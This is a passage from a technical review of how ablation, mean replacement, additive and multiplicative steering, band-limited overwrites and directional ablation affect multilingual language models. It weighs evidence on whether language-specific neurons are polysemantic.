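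The fall on MGSM is harder to explain this way, because the model writes out its reasoning and the study checks only the last number. A model that switched from French to English could still get the number right. But the solutions are long, and one badly chosen word early on can cause errors in the rest. Without a comparison that overwrites random neurons, we cannot tell how much of the 9.44-point fall reflects lost information about the problem.

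Damage to a second language does not prove that the overwritten neurons are polysemantic either. Overwriting the 27 neurons selected for Chinese alone had almost no effect, since 93% of the neurons associated with Chinese also belong to another language's set. When the study overwrote the 232 neurons that Chinese and Japanese share, NLL rose by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese, but these neurons could be responding to characters that the two languages have in common.

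Varying the task while keeping the language fixed helps show whether Hindi neurons carry a task feature. After overwriting these neurons, a researcher could compare scores on a Hindi inference test and a Hindi test that needs no inference, such as copying a word from a passage. If both scores fall, missing language information is the more likely cause. If only the inference score falls, and the two tests were about equally hard beforehand, a task feature becomes more plausible.

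Li and Subramani show why random controls are not enough. They zeroed whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks that they had selected for a task, and on most tasks this did more damage than zeroing a random set. But with one selection method, zeroing the components selected for a task lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than zeroing those selected for other tasks, so the components were important for almost every task.

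### When later layers hide the damage

Overwrites can also do less damage than expected because the rest of the network compensates. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was ablated, another often made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and might teach a network to cope with missing parts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for individual attention heads in several models, but it was incomplete and varied from head to head.

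A small fall in accuracy shows that the model can do the task without the overwritten neurons. The intact model may still use them, because self-repair can compensate when they are overwritten.

In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained small models on English and one of fifteen other languages. They selected the 5% of units in each part of the network that responded most strongly to grammatical rather than ungrammatical sentences, then set them to zero. Accuracy at telling the two kinds of sentence apart fell by about 3%, compared with less than 1% when random units were set to zero.

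Issam and colleagues also zeroed coordinates of whole layers' outputs, selected in the same way. This did no more damage than zeroing random coordinates, but it lowered accuracy by nearly 5% when a translation of the sentence came before it. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later layers compensate for the damage. The units that respond to grammar are mostly in the middle layers without the translation but mostly in the last layers with it, which leaves little of the network to compensate. This is plausible, but zeroing units near the output might also do more damage because they affect the answer more directly.

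Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent self-repair is already present before any ablation. Suppose a neuron adds 5 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron that reads its signal subtracts 2, for a net gain of 3. Removing the signal removes both contributions, so the score falls by 3 rather than 5. The drop is smaller because the later neuron stops subtracting 2, although it looks as if that neuron is compensating for the ablation.

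To test this, they used statements that a model had to judge true or false, each paired with a version that had the opposite answer. In four models, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the right answer. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength λ of these neurons' signal, where 1 is normal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. They then measured how much later neurons and other directions contributed. The results roughly followed a straight line:

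`contribution = own + γ λ`

A negative γ means the later unit opposes the signal, as in the example, where γ is −2. Of 81 units tested, 68 clearly depended on the signal, and 52 of these opposed it. That proportion may not be typical, since Ahmad and colleagues tested only units linked to words for truth or falsity.

Any replacement value v also has a place on this scale:

`λ = 2(m − v) / Δ`

Here m is halfway between the neuron's activations on the two versions of a statement, and Δ is its activation on the opposite version minus its activation on the current one. If a neuron is at 4 on a true statement and 2 on the false version, replacing it with 3 gives λ = 0 for both. Replacing it with zero gives λ = −3 for the true statement and λ = 3 for the false one, which strongly favours the answer "false" instead of removing the signal. The model could then get more true statements wrong and more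 false ones right, with hardly any change in average accuracy.

For the same reason, overwriting activations could push a model towards answering "contradiction" on XNLI without removing any information about the sentences. Accuracy for each of the three answers is therefore more informative than average accuracy.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures repair more directly. After ablating one set of components, it fixes a later component's output at its value from the intact model, so that the later component cannot respond to the change. If the loss rises by 0.3 after the ablation alone and by 0.5 with the later component fixed, that component was compensating for 0.2. The fixed output may still contain information from the ablated components, so this method can underestimate how much the model relied on them.

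### A procedure for testing an overwrite

For a set of Hindi neurons and an inference test, a researcher could combine these controls as follows:

1. Record the neurons' activations at the site of the overwrite, on Hindi text in the test's own format and on other languages.
2. Overwrite the neurons with zero, their Hindi mean, their mean on other languages, a high and a low percentile, and the best constants that a search can find.
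3. If any of these constants restores the score, conclude that the test does not need the variation it removed.
4. If the score stays low, overwrite at least five random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. Match the displacement in standard deviations, and preferably also the change in each block's output.
5. Run the same test in other languages, including one that shares Hindi's script, and run other kinds of test in Hindi.
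6. Count how many answers go from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and report accuracy for each answer separately. Read some of the output if the model writes its own answers.
7. If the score hardly changes, hold later layers at their original outputs to see whether they were compensating.
8. Call the neurons polysemantic only if they also respond to an unrelated feature. To blame the fall on that feature, show that the test uses it and that the remaining neurons do not carry enough of it.

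## Interventions that keep the neuron's variation

Overwriting a neuron with a fixed value changes its activation level and also stops it from responding to the input. Researchers can separate these effects by adding a constant to the activation instead of replacing it. They can also multiply the activation by a factor, or change it only when it is within a certain range.

### Adding a constant

Write h_i for the product g_i u_i, the number that scales neuron i's column. At the product site, the neuron's contribution becomes

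`c d_i` if a researcher replaces h_i with c

`h_i d_i + c d_i` if a researcher adds c to it

Addition keeps the neuron's original contribution, including at the gate site, but there the added term is c u_i d_i, which changes from token to token.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0.2 on "You can leave" and 3.0 on "You cannot leave", with a mean of 1.6:

| Intervention | "You can leave" | "You cannot leave" | Difference |
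|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Replace with 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Add 1.6 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

If a later neuron detects negation whenever its input exceeds 2, it still works after the addition but not after the replacement. So if replacing activations with the mean lowers a score and adding the same mean does not, the variation probably mattered. The size of the change cannot explain the result in this example, because addition moves each activation by 1.6 and replacement by only 1.4.

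The inference is weaker for a more skewed neuron. For the eleven gate activations used earlier, adding the mean moves every value by 0.60, so the average squared displacement is 0.36. Replacing each value with the mean gives an average squared displacement of 2.08, almost six times as much. Replacement might therefore do more harm partly because it disturbs the network more.

Addition can also do harm without removing anything. If the later neuron's threshold were 1.5 instead of 2, adding 1.6 would push the activations for both sentences above it. The activations would still differ by 2.8, but the later neuron could no longer detect the difference.

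The two interventions also leave the neuron at different average activations, 1.6 after replacement and 3.2 after addition. To give both the same average, c, a researcher would replace the activation with c in one run and add c minus the neuron's mean activation in the other. When c is the mean, the added amount is zero, so mean replacement should be compared with the unmodified model.

### Forcing a model to change language

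*Language Arithmetics* compared addition and replacement directly. The study translated six simple questions, such as "What is your name?", into 21 languages and tried to make Llama 3.1 8B answer each one in a language other than the question's. For each target-language neuron, it either added the neuron's mean activation on that language to the gate's output or replaced the output with that mean. An automatic classifier identified the language of the answer.

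The table gives the percentage of answers in the target language, for different shares of neurons selected by LAPE:

| Intervention | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add target mean | 30.5 | 36.6 | 40.7 | 42.7 | 43.3 |
| Replace with target mean | 23.1 | 27.9 | 31.6 | 32.4 | 32.8 |
| Add target mean, zero the question's language | 42.3 | 48.0 | 52.3 | 54.7 | 55.4 |
| Replace with target mean, zero the question's language | 35.7 | 38.9 | 42.8 | 43.0 | 42.8 |

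With the largest share of neurons modified, addition reached 55.4% and replacement 42.8%, but both results also involved setting the neurons of the question's language to zero. Without that step, the comparison is cleaner and addition still leads by 10.5 points. DiffMean, which adds the difference between a neuron's mean on the target language and its mean on the other twenty languages, also did better than replacement, at 37.5%.

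The study suggests that addition works better because it disrupts the model's internal representations less. But addition may also be a stronger intervention. When the question is in German, the Japanese neurons are mostly near zero, so adding their Japanese mean has about the same effect as replacing their activations with it. Once the model starts writing Japanese, these neurons become active on their own, so addition raises them to about twice their Japanese mean, while replacement holds them at the mean. Replacing activations with twice the mean would show whether this difference in strength explains why addition works better.

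Rahmanisa and colleagues found little difference between the median and the maximum as replacement values, which suggests that a larger value does not always help. However, they measured the probability of a short answer, not whether the model kept to a language over a whole reply.

The classifier checks only which language an answer is in. An answer in fluent Japanese counts as a success even if it has nothing to do with the question, so these results provide little evidence about whether replacement destroys task information.

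*Language Arithmetics* also suppressed the neurons of widely used languages, one language at a time. With its English neurons suppressed, Llama sometimes answered English questions in Spanish, French or Russian. Setting the neurons to zero did not have this effect, so the study used −1 in Llama and −2.5 in Mistral Nemo. A SiLU gate never falls below about −0.28, so these values not only switch a neuron off but make it contribute strongly with the opposite sign whenever u_i is large.

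### Why the task gains do not settle the question

The same study added language means during four tasks: translation, XQuAD, XNLI and the reading test Belebele. For most pairs of languages, scores improved modestly, by up to 10–20%, or did not change. Translation and question answering benefited more consistently than the other two tasks. Mondal and colleagues had found no reliable improvement from replacement in the same two models, and *Language Arithmetics* gives three reasons for the different outcome:

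- It tested more languages, from a wider range of language families.
- It added means instead of replacing activations with them, which preserves more of the original context.
- It tested the models without fine-tuning them on the tasks.

Any of these changes could have produced the gains, and only the change from replacement to addition concerns the neurons' variation. The study did not try replacement on the four tasks, so it does not compare the two methods directly. It also computed its means from a corpus of mostly web pages, while Mondal and colleagues used Wikipedia.

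Fine-tuning makes a particularly large difference on XNLI, which matters because an intervention cannot damage inference ability in a model that is only guessing. Mondal and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama scored 75.0% in Hindi and 70.0% in Urdu. Without fine-tuning, Llama scored 28.9% and 13.0%, below the 33% expected from guessing, and Mistral scored between 32.7% and 34.9% in all fifteen languages.

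A model that scores 13% can also improve without getting better at inference. The prompt asks for one of three options, so a model that scores so far below chance probably often gives no valid option. An intervention that only made it choose an option every time could raise its accuracy to 33%. This might explain why Hindi and Urdu gained from activating the neurons of almost any language. *Language Arithmetics* suggests polysemantic neurons as a possible reason, but the gains could occur without them.

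XQuAD is more informative because the models could already do the task, with F1 scores in Hindi of 46.0 for Llama and 38.7 for Mistral. Adding language means usually preserved or improved this ability. But Mondal and colleagues found that replacing activations with a well-chosen constant was usually harmless on XQuAD too. The two studies therefore do not clearly disagree about whether question answering needs these neurons' variation. Testing this would require comparing two interventions in the same fine-tuned model: adding the means to the activations and replacing the activations with the same means.

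### Multiplying activations

*Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models* argues that replacement with constants removes useful variation, and proposes multiplying activations instead. Its method, CLAS, changes the vector h of products in a few late layers:

`h_new = h * (1 − λ M_shared + α M_spec)`

M_spec is 1 for neurons active in only one language and 0 for the rest, and M_shared is 1 for neurons active in several. λ is the number of language-specific neurons divided by the number of shared ones. With 50 language-specific and 1,000 shared neurons, λ is 0.05, so each shared neuron keeps 95% of its activation. The researcher chooses α for each task. Setting α to 0.5, for example, multiplies each language-specific neuron's activation by 1.5.

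The study compared CLAS with mean replacement in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Besides XNLI and XQuAD, it used XStoryCloze (choosing the right ending for a story), PAWS-X (recognising paraphrases) and a quiz about Harry Potter. Scores are averages over languages, in F1 for XQuAD and accuracy for the other tests.

| Test | Llama: unmodified | Llama: mean | Llama: CLAS | Qwen: unmodified | Qwen: mean | Qwen: CLAS |
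|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.0 | 59.1 | 59.1 | 59.3 |
| XStoryCloze | 83.4 | 83.0 | 85.6 | 78.7 | 79.0 | 79.7 |
| PAWS-X | 65.7 | 62.9 | 66.0 | 78.6 | 79.0 | 79.1 |
| Harry Potter | 51.6 | 47.8 | 52.6 | 53.7 | 49.6 | 55.5 |
| XQuAD | 26.9 | 27.0 | 32.1 | 32.7 | 21.8 | 33.9 |

CLAS raised all ten scores, while mean replacement lowered four of them by more than half a point. Some of the gains are too small to distinguish from sampling noise. The quiz, for instance, has only 300 questions per language, so a single language's score has a standard error of almost 3 points.

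The values of α weaken these results as evidence for preserving variation. On XStoryCloze and XQuAD, both models did best at α = −1, which makes the multiplier for language-specific neurons 1 − 1 = 0, so CLAS overwrites them with zero. At the product site, this removes everything they contribute, including any information in u_i. The largest gain in the table, 5.25 points on XQuAD in Llama, therefore came from a setting that removed all of these neurons' variation. The shared neurons kept most of their variation, but the results are not evidence that XQuAD needed the variation in the language-specific ones.

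The gain on XQuAD may also have little to do with understanding. In one example, Llama was asked in German whose English translation of the Bible Luther's had influenced. The unmodified model gave the right name, "William Tyndale", and then kept writing, for fifteen words in total. With CLAS, it gave only the name. If the reference answer is those two words, the longer answer has an F1 of 2 × 2 / (15 + 2), or 0.24, and the shorter one has an F1 of 1, although both are correct.

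CLAS also lowered scores in some languages, which the averages don't show. In Hindi, it lowered F1 on XQuAD from 29.5 to 28.3 in Llama and from 33.1 to 26.0 in Qwen.

### Changing a neuron only within a band

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, propose that a polysemantic neuron may use different levels of activation for different concepts. If so, a researcher could remove one concept by changing the neuron only when its activation is in that concept's band. Their method, NeuronLens, defines the band as

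`mean − 2.5 × standard deviation to mean + 2.5 × standard deviation`

with both statistics computed over texts that belong to the concept. For a normal distribution, this covers about 98.8% of the concept's activations.

Suppose a neuron's activations on sports news have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The band runs from −0.25 to 2.25. If business news has the same spread around a mean of 4, almost all of its activations are outside the band, so the intervention doesn't change them. If the business news mean is 2 instead, about 69% of its activations are in the band, so removing sports also changes the neuron's activation on most business news.

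Haider and colleagues tested the method by trying to make models fail on one category of text while still recognising the others. They ranked neurons by their mean absolute activation on the category and selected the top 30% in Llama 3.2 3B and the top 50% in GPT-2. They set these neurons to zero, either always or only when their activations fell within the band. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on news topics (AG-News), emotions and types of encyclopaedia article (DBPedia-14).

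| Model and test | Target: always | Target: band only | Other categories: always | Other categories: band only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, Emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, AG-News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, Emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

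Limiting the change to the band did about as much damage to the target category but reduced the loss on the other categories by up to 25 points in Llama and 14 in GPT-2. (These figures follow the paper's results table; its introduction attributes the 14-point reduction to Llama.) Llama still lost 48 to 66 points on the other categories, so the intervention was far from selective in that model.

Overlapping bands could explain much of this remaining damage. Haider and colleagues measured how much each neuron's activations overlap between every pair of categories. On DBPedia-14, 86% of these overlaps were below a quarter in BERT, an older language model, compared with only 27% in Llama. On the emotions test, 42% of Llama's overlaps were above three quarters.

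These results do not transfer directly to overwrites of language-specific neurons, because Haider and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a coordinate of the hidden state that a whole layer outputs. These coordinates have roughly normal distributions, whereas gate activations are heavily skewed. For the eleven gate activations used earlier, the band would run from about −3.0 to 4.2. It would include every value except 4.50, so the intervention would zero the neuron on ten tokens and leave it unchanged on the one where it was most active.

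Their evidence for polysemanticity is also weaker than it looks. They call a neuron polysemantic if it is in the top 30% for more than one category, but two random selections of this size would share about 30% of their members by chance. In GPT-2, positive and negative film reviews shared more than 60% of their top neurons. That is well above chance, but a neuron with large activations on all text would rank highly for both categories even if it responded to neither sentiment.

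### Does the band save variation or reduce displacement?

A band-limited overwrite removes less variation than a full one, but it also moves fewer activations away from their normal values. The smaller damage could come from either. Haider and colleagues repeated the DBPedia-14 test on Llama with two other interventions, which helps to separate these causes. One replaced activations with their mean on Wikipedia, and the other, called dampening, multiplied them by a factor between 0 and 1. Averaged over the fourteen categories, accuracy fell by these numbers of points:

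| Intervention | Target: always | Target: band only | Other categories: always | Other categories: band only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 99 | 99 | 91 | 66 |
| Mean | 94 | 94 | 63 | 41 |
| Dampening | 71 | 70 | 32 | 23 |

Setting every activation of the selected neurons to either zero or the mean removes all of their variation. The 28-point difference between the two methods' effects on other categories must therefore come from the replacement values. Even in a study designed around polysemantic neurons, much of the damage from a full overwrite was not due to lost information.

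Dampening preserves some variation and did much less damage to the other categories. The interpretation depends on the dampening factor, which the paper gives as 0.5 in one place and 0.125 in another. If the factor is 0.125, an activation of 4 becomes 0.5, which is almost as far from the original value as zero is. The large difference in damage would then suggest that the model makes good use of even an eighth of the variation. If the factor is 0.5, the activation becomes 2, which is only half as far from the original value as zero is, so the smaller displacement could explain the result.

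### Small additions with unpredictable effects

Adding a constant to a neuron's activation keeps its variation, but the effect is not necessarily simple. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) added constants to individual coordinates of attention heads' outputs, which they also call neurons. They wanted a model to perform tasks such as translating an English word into French without seeing any examples.

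Ernst and colleagues first measured how much each neuron's average activation changed when the prompt contained ten examples. They multiplied this change by an estimate of how strongly the neuron affects the score of the right answer, which gave the neuron's expected benefit. They then looked at the 16 neurons with the highest expected benefit for translation in Llama 3.2 3B. Adding the expected change to some of these neurons lowered the score of the right answer. The effect also did not grow in proportion to the amount added, and the best amount for one neuron depended on how much they had added to another.

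In Llama, an attention head's output is multiplied by a matrix before it is added to the residual stream, so adding a constant to the output shifts the stream by a fixed vector. Adding a constant to a feed-forward neuron at the product site does the same. The non-linear effects must therefore arise in later layers. For example, if a later neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1) and both a and b are 0, adding 1 to only one of them has no effect, but adding 1 to both raises the neuron's output to 1.

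Ernst and colleagues dealt with this by repeatedly adjusting which neurons to change and by how much. Changing 64 neurons this way gave average accuracies of 86% to 98% across three models and two groups of tasks, compared with 1% to 28% for the unmodified models. Choosing 64 neurons once and scaling all the additions by the same factor gave only 53% to 74%.

This complicates the comparison between adding and replacing a language's means. If addition lowers a score, the loss may come from harmful shifts in a few neurons, or from shifts that do harm only in combination. Adding every mean at full strength is also unlikely to be the best way to use addition.

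### Removing a language feature instead of its neurons

The superposition account makes another prediction. If a neuron carries several features because their directions overlap with its axis, removing one feature's direction should do less harm to the others than overwriting the neurons that carry it. Researchers can do this with directional ablation, which subtracts the part of a vector x that lies along a direction d of length 1:

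`x' = x − d (d · x)`

The three-feature layer from the superposition example shows the difference. Its features are 120° apart in two neurons, and feature 2 lies mostly on neuron 2. These are the readouts for the three features:

| Feature present | No change | Neuron 2 set to zero | Direction of feature 2 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| Feature 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0, 0 |
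| Feature 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0, 0.75 |

Overwriting neuron 2 makes features 2 and 3 indistinguishable, while directional ablation removes feature 2 completely and leaves the other two easy to read. In general, a feature whose direction overlaps the removed one by c keeps 1 − c² of its readout. At an overlap of 0.01, which is typical of very wide layers, it would lose only a ten-thousandth of its strength.

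Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied directional ablation to languages. They used existing sparse autoencoders for the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. To find the features for a language, they scored each feature by its mean activation on that language minus its average on nine others. A feature with a high score is not always exclusive to one language. One feature in Gemma 2 2B scored about 15.4 for Chinese, with mean activations of 16.51 on Chinese, 4.69 on Japanese, 2.49 on Korean and 1.98 or less on each of the rest.

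For each language and layer, Deng and colleagues removed the two features with the highest scores and measured the loss on text, which corresponds to NLL. The loss rose much more in the features' own language than in the others. Removing French features in Gemma 2 2B had almost no effect on Japanese in any layer. It affected Spanish in some layers, mainly because the second French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features in six of them. In French, removing both features sometimes raised the loss by more than the sum of the increases from removing each one alone, which suggests that each can partly replace the other.

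This fits the prediction, but overwriting neurons can also damage one language and spare the rest, as it did in the 2026 study of gate and product sites. The lack of damage to Japanese therefore does not show that directional ablation is more selective than overwriting neurons. A stronger test would be to check whether removing the feature "this text is French" spares other features that the model needs in French, such as negation. Deng and colleagues measured only the loss on text, which does not show whether those features survive.

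Directional ablation also has the same weakness as setting a neuron to zero. On French text, the French direction is normally well above zero. Removing it takes away its variation, but also leaves the model with a signal typical of text that is not French. To remove only the variation, a researcher could set the component along the direction to its French mean:

`x' = x − d (d · x) + d (mean of d · x on French text)`

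Another experiment by Deng and colleagues suggests that the activation level matters because it carries information about the context. They put French and Korean nouns at the end of Spanish sentences. Compared with when the nouns stood alone, the Spanish features were more active on them and the French and Korean features were less active. A feature's activation seems to depend on the language of the passage as well as that of the current word. This supports the idea that some language-specific neurons supply a steady signal about the language.

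A language feature can also control when an intervention happens. To make a model continue French text in Japanese, Deng and colleagues added a steering vector only on tokens where the French features were active. They did this in three consecutive layers and compared it with adding a vector to every token in a single layer. The selective version produced the right language more often in 21 of 27 combinations of model and language, usually with a lower loss on text in other languages. As with NeuronLens, not intervening when the feature was absent seemed to reduce side effects, although the number of layers also differed.

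Haider and colleagues conclude that autoencoder features also mix related concepts. When they used these features to remove categories from Gemma 2 2B, band-limited changes again did less damage to other categories than switching the features off. Mondal and colleagues, however, intervened in the hidden layer, not the residual stream. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* is closer to their setting because it finds language features within the feed-forward network. These features influence both multilingual performance and the language of the output.

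Comparing both interventions on Hindi inference would test Mondal and colleagues' explanation directly. One run would replace the Hindi neurons' activations with their Hindi means, and the other would set the Hindi directions in the same layers to their Hindi means. If accuracy fell only in the first run, and shifting random neurons' activations equally far did no harm, the Hindi neurons probably carry something else the task needs. If accuracy fell equally in both runs, the more likely cause would be the loss of variation in the language signal itself.
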